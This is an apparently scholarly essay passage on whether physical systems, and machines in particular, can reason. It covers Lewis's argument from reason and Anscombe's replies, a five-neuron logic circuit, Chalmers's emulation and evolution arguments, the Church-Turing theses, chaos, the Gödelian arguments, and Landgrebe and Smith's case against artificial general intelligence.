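Elizabeth Anscombe, then a young philosopher at Oxford, replied in a paper to the university's Socratic Club on 2 February 1948. As Smilde explains, she agreed with Lewis that naturalism was untenable but thought his argument against it was bad. One of her criticisms was that Lewis had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. If a juror believes that a man is guilty because she dislikes his accent, her belief has an irrational cause and we should distrust it. The movement of atoms in her brain is a non-rational cause. It gives us no particular reason to expect a mistake, and atoms also move in the brain of a juror who has followed the evidence.

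Anscombe also questioned what it means to explain something "fully". An explanation answers a question, and a complete answer to one question can leave others open. Reppert, who quotes her on this, gives the example of a soda can on a bookshelf. It is there because he put it there, because he wanted it recycled, because of gravity, and because it is a cylinder and not a sphere. These explanations can all be true at once. In the same way, a physiologist might completely explain the movements in a juror's brain, and it could still be true that the juror thinks the defendant is guilty because his fingerprints were on the safe.

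Lewis accepted the first of these criticisms, and for the edition of 1960 he rewrote most of the chapter around two meanings of "because". Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday; Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet. The lobster caused the illness. His staying in bed didn't cause it, but is a ground for believing in it. *Miracles* now needed an argument about how the two are connected, and the lecture notes *Lecture #3* reconstruct it in steps, which come to this:

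1. If anyone knows that naturalism is true, then human inference is in general reasonable.
2. If having or lacking good grounds makes no causal difference to what people infer, then human inference is not in general reasonable.
3. If naturalism is true, having or lacking good grounds makes no causal difference to what people infer.
4. Therefore, if naturalism is true, nobody knows that it is.

Anscombe's point about explanations does not refute this version. Suppose a student tosses a coin to decide whether to believe a theorem. It lands heads, so he believes it, and he then learns the proof by heart. He can now give excellent grounds for his belief, and the coin toss explains why he holds it. These two explanations are compatible, but he doesn't believe the theorem because of the proof, and would have rejected it if the coin had landed tails. For a belief to be rational, the grounds must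 be part of why the person holds it. It isn't enough that someone could give both a causal explanation and a rational one. In 1981 Anscombe called the new chapter an improvement, but thought that Lewis's own question still had no answer: "What is the connection between grounds and the actual occurrence of the belief?"

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga has a related argument about evolution. In Christianity Today's *Evolution vs. Naturalism*, he claims that nobody can rationally accept both evolution and naturalism. Natural selection favours animals that behave in useful ways, and it affects their beliefs only through their behaviour. A man who runs away from a tiger survives whether he believes that it will eat him or wants to stroke it and believes that running away is the best way to do so. Plantinga argues that if evolution and naturalism are both true, we can't expect most of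 our beliefs to be true, so anyone who accepts both has a reason to doubt all her beliefs, including those two. DePoe, in *The Self-Defeat of Naturalism*, says the most important difference between this argument and Lewis's is the standard of rational thought. Plantinga asks whether our faculties are reliable, while Lewis asks whether we believe things because of our grounds. DePoe prefers Lewis's version.

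The man in Plantinga's example escapes the tiger only because he wants to stroke it. If he wanted to get away, his false belief would lead him to stand still. A false belief that produces the right action in one situation tends to produce the wrong one when combined with other desires, so animals that face many different situations should do better with beliefs that are roughly true. This is a good reply for beliefs about tigers but a weaker one for beliefs about metaphysics, because mistakes about metaphysics did not kill our ancestors. But Plantinga's argument does not show that a physical system cannot be reliable, because it depends on how our brains came about. Someone who believed that God had designed the brain as a reliable mechanism could accept every step of it.

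### A circuit that draws a conclusion

Lewis's revised argument fails if grounds can make a causal difference in a purely physical system. They can, because the validity of many inferences depends only on their form. *The Argument from Reason* (2011), a reply to Reppert on the blog Secular Frontier, gives an example in nonsense words: if all flombs are bloops, and all bloops are shimbs, then all flombs are shimbs. We don't need to know what a flomb is to see that this follows. Physical things can have a form too, and an engineer can arrange them so that one state causes another only if the sentence represented by the second follows from the sentences represented by the first.

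The simplest parts for this purpose are the model nerve cells of McCulloch and Pitts, which fire if the weighted total of their inputs reaches a threshold. Let a cell have two inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 2. If 1 means "on" and 0 means "off", it behaves like this:

| First input | Second input | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
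| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The cell fires only when both inputs are on, so it computes the logical operation AND. With a threshold of 1, it would fire when either input was on, so it would compute OR. A cell with a single input of weight −1 and a threshold of 0 computes NOT, because the total is 0 when the input is off and −1 when it is on.

A circuit of five cells can carry out a short inference. Each cell stands for a sentence, and the circuit accepts that sentence when the cell is on.

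- R: It is raining.
- A: If it is raining, the pitch is wet.
- W: The pitch is wet.
- B: If the pitch is wet, the match is off.
- M: The match is off.

Wires run from R and A to W, and from W and B to M. W and M are AND cells like the one in the table. When R, A and B are on, W receives 1 + 1 = 2 and fires. M then receives 1 from W and 1 from B, so it fires too. The circuit has gone from three premises to the conclusion that the match is off.

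If we start again with R off, W receives only 1 and stays off. M then receives only 1, from B, and also stays off. If we instead switch on M, A and B by hand, R stays off because no wire leads back to it. This is the correct result, because the match might have been called off because the referee is ill. Inferring rain from the cancellation would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

We can check that W never takes us from truth to falsehood. There are four possible cases, since it is either raining or not and the pitch is either wet or dry. "It is raining" is true only in the two cases with rain. "If it is raining, the pitch is wet" is false when it is raining and the pitch is dry. Both sentences can therefore be true only when it is raining and the pitch is wet, and in that case "The pitch is wet" is also true. The same reasoning applies to M and to every other cell in a longer chain.

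An electrician could explain everything in this circuit by its voltages, without mentioning rain or logic. Yet M came on because R, A and B were on, and its sentence follows from theirs. If any of these grounds had been missing, the conclusion would not have appeared. The physical states that represent the grounds cause the conclusion, whereas the student's proof made no difference to his belief. This answers Anscombe's question for at least one system, and it is a counterexample to the claim that grounds can make no causal difference if nature is all there is.

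### What Reppert would say about the circuit

Reppert argues that computers reason only by convention, because their designers and users interpret what they do. He accepts that one event can have explanations at different levels, but thinks that this happens in two ways. Sometimes the physical structure guarantees the higher-level description, as the position of every brick guarantees that there is a wall. In other cases the description depends on convention, as certain slips of paper are money only because people treat them as money. Conventions need people who can already reason, so they can't explain how reason arises in a physical world. They also have no effect on how things work. A baseball from a famous game, for example, breaks a window no more easily than any other baseball.

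He is right that the labels on the circuit are not part of its structure. If we let "off" stand for true and "on" for false, the AND cell becomes an OR cell, because its output is then true whenever at least one input is true. Nothing inside the cell favours either reading, but the circuit's connections to the world might. Suppose that a rain sensor switches on R, and that M locks the gates of the ground. If "on" meant false, R would mean that it was not raining whenever rain fell on the sensor, and M would lock the gates whenever it meant that the match was going ahead. John Searle has argued that manipulating symbols can never give them meaning, and a sensor and a lock may well not be enough for real understanding. But they give us a reason, independent of anyone's agreement, to prefer one reading.

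Reppert also quotes the philosopher William Hasker, who argues that a computer is no more an independent source of rational thought than a television set is of news, because its rationality belongs to its designers. This reasonably explains how the circuit came to exist, but not how it runs. Five cells connected in the same way by trial and error would fire in the same order. The objection is also awkward for Reppert, who thinks that a rational God gave people a measure of His own rationality. If people can reason even though a creator gave them the ability, the fact that engineers gave a machine its ability is no reason to deny that it can reason.

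In *Victor Reppert on What Governs Reason*, Reppert (2009) argues that a person who reasons must also recognise that the rule is correct. The circuit uses modus ponens, which takes us from "P" and "If P, then Q" to "Q", but it conforms to this rule without recognising anything.

Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 why recognition can't always come first. In his story, a tortoise accepts "P" and "If P, then Q", but won't accept "Q" until Achilles adds a premise saying that the first two imply it. The tortoise then asks for another premise saying that these three imply "Q", and so on without end. Anyone who reasons must at some point go from premises to a conclusion without first consulting a rule, and a mechanism can do that. Checking a rule is a separate ability, which machines can also have. A short program could go through the four cases above and confirm that modus ponens is valid.

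The argument from reason is a family of arguments, and the circuit doesn't answer all of them. *Critical Review of Victor Reppert’s Defense of the Argument from Reason* (Carrier, 2004) discusses six. The circuit is most relevant to the two about how thoughts can cause other thoughts and how logical laws can affect what anyone thinks. It does little to answer the argument from the unity of consciousness, according to which a single conscious mind must hold all the steps of an inference together. *Microphysicalism and Rationality* (Van Dyk, 2020) concludes that Hasker's and Reppert's versions are at best incomplete, but defends a repaired one.

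### From circuits to symbol systems

The Logic Theorist, which visitors to the Dartmouth conference could see in 1956, could deduce much more than five cells can. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had developed this program to find proofs in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, notes that its design came from observing how people prove theorems in this logic. It went on to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic.

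Newell and Simon generalised from programs like this in 1976. They defined a physical symbol system as one that combines physical patterns, called symbols, into larger structures, called expressions, and has processes that produce new expressions from old ones. Computers that do algebra or play chess are examples. Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". This means that anything generally intelligent, including a person, must be a physical symbol system, and that a symbol system of the right kind could be generally intelligent.

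The neural networks behind today's language models do not depend on this hypothesis. Each cell in the five-cell circuit stands for a sentence, but most individual weights in a large trained network stand for nothing that anyone can name. If the binary digits in the computer's memory counted as symbols, every program would be a symbol system and the hypothesis would be almost empty. If symbols have to stand for something recognisable, a network that solved general problems without using them internally would be evidence that symbol systems aren't necessary, though it would leave open whether they are sufficient. Language models complicate this slightly because they read and write words, which are symbols, and often write out their intermediate steps. But they compute each next word by arithmetic on long lists of numbers, which is not the manipulation of expressions that Newell and Simon had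 in mind.

A trained network also lacks the circuit's guarantee that true premises will lead to a true conclusion, and so do people. For example, many people who are told that the match is off whenever it rains, and that the match is off, will infer that it is raining. The five-cell circuit is enough to show that physical causation and valid inference are compatible. It isn't evidence that the brain contains cells wired the same way, and the mistakes people make with "if" suggest that much of human reasoning is less strictly logical.

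## Can a computer approximate what the brain does?

An engineer can build the five-cell circuit because she knows which rule she wants it to follow. Nobody knows what rules a human brain follows when a person plans a holiday or doubts a rumour, or whether it follows rules at all. But people might still build a reasoning machine by copying the brain in enough detail, even if they never understood why its workings amount to reasoning.

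### The emulation argument

Chalmers turned this idea into an argument in 2010. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate this machine, there will be artificial intelligence.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be artificial intelligence before long.

He uses "artificial intelligence" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research, or a general loss of interest in it.

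Chalmers argues from biology and physics that the brain is a machine. He thinks people will be able to emulate it because we can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, and we could emulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts closely enough. He adds that biologists keep getting better at understanding and simulating the body's machines, and he sees no sign of a limit. An emulation would be intelligent almost by definition, since it would reproduce the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.

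He also lists three objections to the argument. The philosopher J. R. Lucas held that the brain is more than a machine. Dreyfus and Penrose held that no computing machine will ever emulate it. Searle and Block held that an emulation might have no mind. This last objection is about whether the right behaviour is enough for thought, not whether a computer can produce that behaviour.

The article drew more than twenty commentaries, which Awret (2012) surveys in his *Introduction*. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued that the brain is non-computational. Francis Heylighen, who works on artificial intelligence, objected that a brain is inseparable from its surroundings. The philosopher Arkady Plotnitsky denied that anyone can simulate microphysical processes as closely as they like. If he is right, Chalmers needs another reason to think people could emulate a brain.

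### Three theses about computers

Some people think that work by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing in 1936 answers Plotnitsky. Both asked whether a procedure could decide, for any formula of elementary logic, whether it is a theorem. To prove that no such procedure exists, they had to define "procedure". Informally, a procedure is a finite list of instructions that a clerk could follow with pencil and paper, without any insight, as in long division. Turing defined it exactly using the Turing machine. Church's definition looked quite different but covered the same functions. The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could calculate by following such instructions.

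The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that there are many functions no Turing machine can compute. Each Turing machine has a finite table of rules, so we could arrange all the tables in one endless list. We can't do the same for the functions that turn whole numbers into whole numbers. Given any list of them, f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, we can define a new function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. This function differs from each fₙ at n, so it isn't on the list. There are therefore more functions than Turing machines, and most functions have no machine that can compute them.

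The Church–Turing thesis is about what a person can compute by following rules, so to conclude anything about brains in general, we need the physical Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can compute any physical process to any desired accuracy. Copeland and Shagrir stress in *Physical Computability Theses* that the physical thesis applies to physical systems whether or not they carry out effective procedures. Copeland writes in *The Broad Conception of Computation* that neither Turing nor Church ever claimed that Turing machines can compute whatever any machine can.

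*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes a related principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. Under this principle, a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. Deutsch showed that ordinary Turing machines can't do this for quantum systems, so he introduced a universal quantum computer that could.

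| | What it covers | Which machine is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Church–Turing thesis | Whatever a person could calculate by following finite instructions | A Turing machine |
| Physical Church–Turing thesis | Any physical process, to any desired accuracy | A Turing machine |
| Deutsch's principle | Any finitely realisable physical system, perfectly | A universal quantum computer |

An ordinary computer can approximate a quantum one, but doing so can require far more memory and time. A full description of n two-state quantum particles contains 2ⁿ numbers. Describing 50 particles takes about a quadrillion numbers, and describing 300 takes more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

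The physical thesis and Deutsch's principle are both conjectures about the laws of nature, and physicists don't yet know all of those laws. In an online discussion of *The Unexplained Intellect*, a reader asked its author, who accepts the physical thesis, why we should be confident that the fundamental laws will turn out to be computable. The author agreed that the thesis assumes the laws contain no "oracles", processes that give answers no Turing machine could compute.

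### The Church–Turing fallacy

In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) criticised a common argument that bypasses the physical thesis. The argument is that the brain is a mechanism, and Church and Turing showed what mechanisms can compute, so a Turing machine can do what the brain does. Piccinini credits Jack Copeland with naming this the Church–Turing fallacy. The original Church–Turing thesis applies only to what is computable in the ordinary mathematical sense, so it can't show that the brain's activity is computable.

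One of Piccinini's examples comes from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who wrote in 1990 that a standard computer with the right program, enough memory and enough time can compute any "rule-governed" function. But no machine can compute the function that records which programs eventually stop, even though that function is systematic too.

Piccinini also distinguishes a modest physical thesis, about mechanisms that compute, from a bold one, about all physical systems. In *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis* (2011), he defended only the modest thesis, which we can apply to the brain only if we already know that the brain computes. The bold thesis would apply to the brain either way, but he thinks it would give little support to anyone who wants to explain the mind as computation, because it would apply equally to things that have no minds.

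This criticism is less of a problem for Chalmers than for the people Piccinini was criticizing, who claimed that the brain is a kind of computer. The emulation argument requires only that a computer can model the brain, as it can model a river. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, such a model does not imply that the river computes.

Even so, the fact that the brain is physical is far from enough to show that a machine could have a mind. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sets out three conditions for drawing that conclusion. The paper is about consciousness, but the conditions apply to mental abilities in general.

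- The brain's relevant dynamics must be computable in principle.
- The computation must be tractable, meaning that hardware people could actually build could finish it in a reasonable time.
- The simulation must preserve the functional organisation on which mental states depend, which is the pattern of causes and effects linking inputs, internal states and outputs.

The chess program that searches every line to the end of the game meets the first condition but not the second. A simulation that tracked only the brain's temperature and blood flow might be accurate and need little computing power, but it would leave out which cells send signals to which, so it couldn't solve a problem. If we judge rationality by behaviour, organisation matters only as far as it affects what the system would do. This is probably a weaker requirement than the one for consciousness.

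### Smooth quantities in a digital machine

A digital computer handles separate numbers at separate moments, but the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane varies smoothly. The computer has to replace that smooth change with steps, and whether the brain's dynamics are computable depends on what happens to the resulting error.

Suppose a cell's voltage is 10 millivolts above its resting level, and the excess leaks away at a rate of a tenth of its current value per millisecond. If V is the excess and t is the time in milliseconds, then dV/dt = −V/10. By calculus, the excess after 10 milliseconds is 10/e, or about 3.679 millivolts. A computer can approximate this by moving in steps of one millisecond and subtracting a tenth of the excess each time. It gets 9, then 8.1, and after ten steps about 3.487. With steps of a tenth of a millisecond, it subtracts a hundredth each time and reaches about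 3.660. With steps of a hundredth of a millisecond, it reaches about 3.677.

Each time we make the step ten times shorter, the error shrinks by a factor of about ten, so with enough computation we can approximate this cell as accurately as we want. Piccinini notes that most computer models in science use numerical methods of this general kind, which start from known equations.

Smoothness does matter in some stranger cases. Chandaria and colleagues cite Hava Siegelmann's argument that a neural network could in principle compute what no Turing machine can, if the strengths of its connections were exact real numbers. A number with infinitely many digits can hold an infinite amount of information. For example, its nth digit could record whether the nth program ever stops. But a real synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, would have to hold such a number exactly, and if heat disturbs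 the tenth digit, all the digits after it are useless.

Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found differential equations whose exact solutions a discrete machine cannot compute. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) treats as an open question whether brains compute anything of this sort.

In 1950, Turing answered the objection from continuity without claiming that a computer could match a continuous machine exactly. He granted that the nervous system doesn't work in discrete steps, and that a small error in the estimated size of an impulse entering a nerve cell might make a large difference to the impulse leaving it. He then considered a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, which solved equations through physical motion instead of digits.

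Turing said that a digital computer couldn't predict the analyser's exact answer, but it could give the right sort of answer. Asked for the value of π, it might choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

If the analyser's errors follow these probabilities and are independent of the computer's, the two machines will agree only about 37 per cent of the time. (The chance that both say 3.14 is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30, and matches on the other four answers add the rest.) Two analysers of the same design would agree just as rarely, so the low rate of agreement does not show that the computer is a poor imitation.

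### Errors that grow

A small error in the starting voltage fades away in the leaking nerve cell, but in a chaotic system a small error grows until it makes the prediction useless. A brain has billions of interacting quantities, and Piccinini explains that chaos can arise when more than two quantities interact in a sufficiently complicated nonlinear way, which means roughly that their effects are not proportional to their causes.

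Suppose that a simulated brain starts out exactly like the original, except that one quantity is wrong by one part in a million, and that this error doubles every 10 milliseconds. (These figures are only for illustration.) After ten doublings, or 100 milliseconds, the error is still only about 0.1 per cent. After twenty doublings, or 200 milliseconds, it is about as large as the quantity itself.

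More accurate measurement doesn't help much. Measuring the quantity a million times more accurately would gain us only another 200 milliseconds. To follow the original for one second, or a hundred doublings, we would need to know the quantity to about thirty decimal places, and to follow it for one minute we would need about 1,800.

A computer can easily store a number with 1,800 decimal places, but no instrument can measure a voltage to anywhere near thirty. Chaos therefore prevents us from measuring the brain's starting state precisely enough to predict what it will do, but the physical Church–Turing thesis could still be true of a brain that nobody could ever predict.

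### One course of events or typical behaviour

How much this matters depends on what an emulation has to match. Piccinini concludes that, by any standard strict enough to be interesting, it is "far from true" that computers can approximate every physical system. He gives random and chaotic systems as exceptions, because a computation can indicate only the courses a random system might take, not the one it does take, and can stay close to a chaotic system's actual course only briefly. But he also thinks that how closely a model should mimic its subject depends on what the model is for, and Chalmers requires only approximate patterns of behaviour.

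Even a brain would not pass the stricter test if it were compared with itself. Synapses often fail to release their chemical signal when an impulse arrives, and the tiny channels in a nerve cell's membrane open and close partly at random. If we could return a woman's brain to its state at noon yesterday, as exactly as any instrument could check, and let it run again, its activity would soon take a different course, but she would still have the same memories and be able to add.

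Suppose someone takes two similar tests, each with a hundred logic problems. She gets 81 right on one and 83 on the other, and most of her mistakes involve double negatives. If a program gets 82 right and makes the same kinds of mistake, then on this evidence it differs from her no more than her two results differ from each other. Similarly, climate scientists can model how much warmer summers in Paris are than winters, even though they can't forecast the weather there on a particular day ten years from now.

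This doesn't excuse every error. If a simulation made all the synapses that calm the brain's activity slightly too weak, the activity might build up into something like an epileptic seizure on every run. The emulation has to get the probabilities right, so its builders would have to know which of the brain's details affect its typical behaviour, and this remains hard to discover. Chalmers claims that we can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like. His argument doesn't require that much accuracy, but it still requires a lot.

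### Gödel's theorem

Lucas and Penrose argued that the brain does something no computer can do, however accurate the model. They started from a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof that a machine could check, and it is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Slightly simplified, the theorem is that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true sentence of arithmetic unproved.

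Gödel showed how to construct such a sentence, G, which amounts to "This system does not prove G". If the system proved G, a machine could check the proof, so the system could also prove that the proof exists. That contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, which means G is true. Gödel's second theorem is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

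In 1961 Lucas used this roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that some computer proves exactly the sentences of arithmetic that a certain mathematician can prove.
2. The computer's proofs form a formal system, so there is a sentence G for it.
3. If the system is consistent, the computer cannot prove G.
4. The mathematician can see that G is true.
5. Therefore the computer does not match the mathematician after all.

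The standard rebuttal, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave before Lucas's paper appeared, is that the mathematician may not be able to see that G is true. She can prove that G is true if the system is consistent, but the computer can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that the system is consistent. She may know this about a simple system with familiar axioms. But a system that matched everything she could ever prove might be as complicated as her brain, and she would have no obvious way to check its consistency.

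Mathematicians make mistakes about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him they led to a contradiction. Campero and colleagues summarise the argument as relying on our ability to intuit the consistency of many formal systems. Doing this for many systems isn't enough, because Lucas needs the mathematician to do it for the particular system that matches her.

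To allow for mathematicians' mistakes, Penrose considered what they could in principle establish beyond doubt. He concluded that they do not use any procedure they could know to be sound. Gödel's theorem does not rule out that they use a sound procedure without being able to know that it is sound, though Penrose thought this implausible. Turing had made the simpler point in 1950 that, although any particular machine has limits of this kind, nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of them.

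Penrose also proposed a physical basis for his conclusion. He thinks the brain uses a non-computable process in quantum gravity, and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this occurs in microtubules, tiny tubes inside nerve cells. Chandaria and colleagues report the physicist Max Tegmark's calculation that delicate quantum states in the brain would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, while nerve cells take at least ten billion times longer to do anything. Hameroff and two co-authors disputed the calculation, and some researchers have since reported quantum effects in microtubules at room temperature, though these claims remain contested. Even if they are correct, they wouldn't be enough to support Penrose's conclusion, because a computer can calculate known quantum effects, though perhaps very slowly. His argument requires a new law of physics whose effects a computer can't calculate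 at all.

### The case that nobody can obtain the model

Landgrebe and Smith defend a strict materialism and do not rely on Gödel, but they argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible because nobody can obtain an adequate model of what produces human intelligence. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so extra computing power does not help without an adequate model. Landgrebe and Smith think mathematics can model complex systems, such as a person living in a society, only partially and for limited purposes. By their definition, complex systems evolve, change with their context and have no fixed space of possible states, among other things.

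Their formal argument is about ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if one very long run gives the same average as many separate runs observed at one moment. For example, rolling one die a million times gives the same average as rolling a million dice once each.

They take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Suppose everyone starts with $100. After two rounds, a quarter of the players have $225, half have $90 and a quarter have $36, for an average of $110.25. The average grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often loses 10 per cent of their wealth every two rounds, and in the long run almost everyone's wealth approaches zero.

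Machine learning normally assumes that the situations a system will face come from the same distribution as its training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic, so past examples are not a fair sample of what comes next, and good results in training don't guarantee good performance later. This warning is sound, but a system can succeed without a guarantee, and brains also learn from a limited past. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. Computers can also handle some non-ergodic processes, since a few lines of code can simulate Peters's gamble. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems, so their case depends on the claim that people can't obtain models of those systems.

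They object to the argument from Deutsch's principle because the principle is unproven. They add that simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the environment. They also say that even an exact simulation would follow only one possible course of a non-ergodic system, so it could not predict an open environment.

Nobody is going to measure 10²⁶ particles, but an emulator would need those measurements only if the state of every particle mattered to how people reason. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the behaviour depends on the whole system, since even partial disturbances, such as intoxication, impair it. Intoxication shows that some molecular changes matter, but many others don't. For example, nerve cells replace most of the proteins at their synapses within weeks, and the person goes on reasoning much as before. The objection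 about following only one course also seems irrelevant to the aim. A person lives only one life and can't predict an open environment either. A machine that coped with its surroundings as sensibly as a person does would be intelligent by the behavioural measure.

Landgrebe and Smith are more persuasive against a popular argument from the universal approximation theorem. According to this theorem, a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like. They point out that this shows that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. The theorem also assumes a fixed function to approximate, and they doubt that human behaviour is one.

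They call artificial general intelligence mathematically impossible, but they grant that their position is compatible with simulating a brain in principle. They do not claim that a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable once known. Their argument is therefore mostly about what people can build, and it counts against Chalmers's premise that people will have the capacity to emulate a brain.

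Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail on text sequences absent from their training material. In support, they cite OpenAI's finding that 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems it audited in a popular programming test had serious flaws, and that models could reproduce some of the solutions from memory. They admit that a faulty test does not show that an ability is missing. Chen and his co-authors cite correct solutions to open mathematical problems, which count against the prediction because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had found, even if it had seen all the techniques involved.

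### Machines that are not classical computers

Chalmers's argument allows for the possibility that no ordinary computer can emulate the brain. He concludes that there will be artificial intelligence, but not that it must be a classical computer, or even a computer of any kind. If the brain is a mechanism that depends on unusual processes, people could in principle build something else that uses the same processes.

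This meets Dreyfus's objection most easily, because the non-symbolic mechanism he allowed for could be a neural network, which can run on an ordinary computer. Meeting Penrose's objection would require new hardware. If nerve cells use a non-computable quantum process, engineers who understood it might build devices that use it too.

The fallback also answers the objection that the brain depends on smooth quantities that no digital computer can represent. Campero and colleagues observe that the objection would rule out digital systems but not hardware modelled on the brain. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, similarly deny that computation could produce consciousness but leave open whether some other artificial system could have it.

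Lucas's argument applies only to machines whose output forms a formal system. He considered the possibility that a sufficiently complicated construction might escape the argument, but he would not have called such a construction a machine. Chalmers's argument does not depend on whether it is called one.

The fallback doesn't answer a dualist who believes that reasoning requires something non-physical that people can neither create nor copy. It also doesn't fully answer Landgrebe and Smith, because someone who copies a brain in unusual hardware still has to know what to copy. But evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of them, so the lack of a model doesn't rule out every way of making a mind.

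Relying on the fallback weakens the conclusion. If reasoning depended on processes found only in materials very similar to nerve cells, people might have to grow an artificial reasoner in a laboratory instead of programming it. A reasoner grown this way would satisfy Chalmers's argument, but it would give no reason to expect a digital computer to be rational.

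## From possible in principle to buildable

Even if some machine could do what a brain does, people might never be able to build one. A burglar can in principle open any combination lock by trying every combination. But if the lock has thirty dials with ten digits each, trying them all at a billion combinations a second would take about 30 trillion years, more than two thousand times the age of the universe. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

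Chalmers mentions four ways people might build intelligence: emulating a brain, evolving programs by variation and selection, writing a program directly, or making a system that learns. He doubts that direct programming will succeed but rules out none of the four. He also argues that people will succeed by one method or another.

### The argument from evolution

In its revised form, Chalmers's evolutionary argument runs:

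1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and nonmiraculously.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically and nonmiraculously, then people can produce artificial intelligence before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be artificial intelligence before long.

The reason for step 2 is that evolution has no foresight and keeps whatever variations happen to leave more offspring. If such a process can find a design for intelligence, people who can think ahead should be able to find one much faster. An earlier version of the argument lacked the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Because step 1 now includes them, anyone who thinks evolution needed divine help or extraordinary luck has to deny that step.

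Luck is the difficult case, because our own existence may be very weak evidence of how much luck evolution needed. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare two hypotheses. One is that a smooth path leads from the simplest nervous systems to human intelligence, and most planets with life produce it. The other is that evolution needs so much luck that only one living planet in 10^1000 does.

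To illustrate the problem with smaller numbers, suppose ten million planets have life. Intelligence appears on half of them if it evolves easily, and on one in a million if it is hard to evolve.

| | Easy to evolve | Hard to evolve |
|---|---|---|
| Planets with life | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Planets where intelligence evolves | 5,000,000 | 10 |
| Share of civilisations that find intelligence evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |

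If a visitor from outside picked one of these planets at random and found intelligence there, that would be strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because the finding is 500,000 times more likely if it does. The inhabitants, however, did not pick their planet at random. Every civilisation that considers the question finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, because nobody lives on the planets where it didn't.

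How much this harms the argument depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom work through the two leading approaches. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Whether intelligence evolves easily or not, all these beings find that it evolved on their planet, so anyone who began with even odds should keep those odds. According to the Self-Indication Assumption, you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If there are 5,000,000 civilisations when evolution is easy and 10 when it is hard, even odds become 500,000 to 1 in favour of easy evolution, just as they would for the visitor. Someone who started out thinking hard evolution a thousand times more likely would still end up at 500 to 1 against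 it.

The Self-Indication Assumption therefore rescues the argument, but with almost no use of fossil evidence. More strangely, it also implies that anyone who gives even a small probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in such a world. People who can't accept this need evidence from the history of life that a selection effect could not have produced.

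Some of that evidence comes from animals that are not our ancestors. Our own ancestry must contain every step towards human intelligence, or we wouldn't be here to observe it, but other lineages needn't contain similar steps. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately from us. This suggests that getting from a primitive nervous system to a fairly intelligent animal did not take extraordinary luck. It doesn't show that octopus intelligence could be scaled up to ours, or that nervous systems are easy to evolve, since all these animals inherited theirs from the same ancestor.

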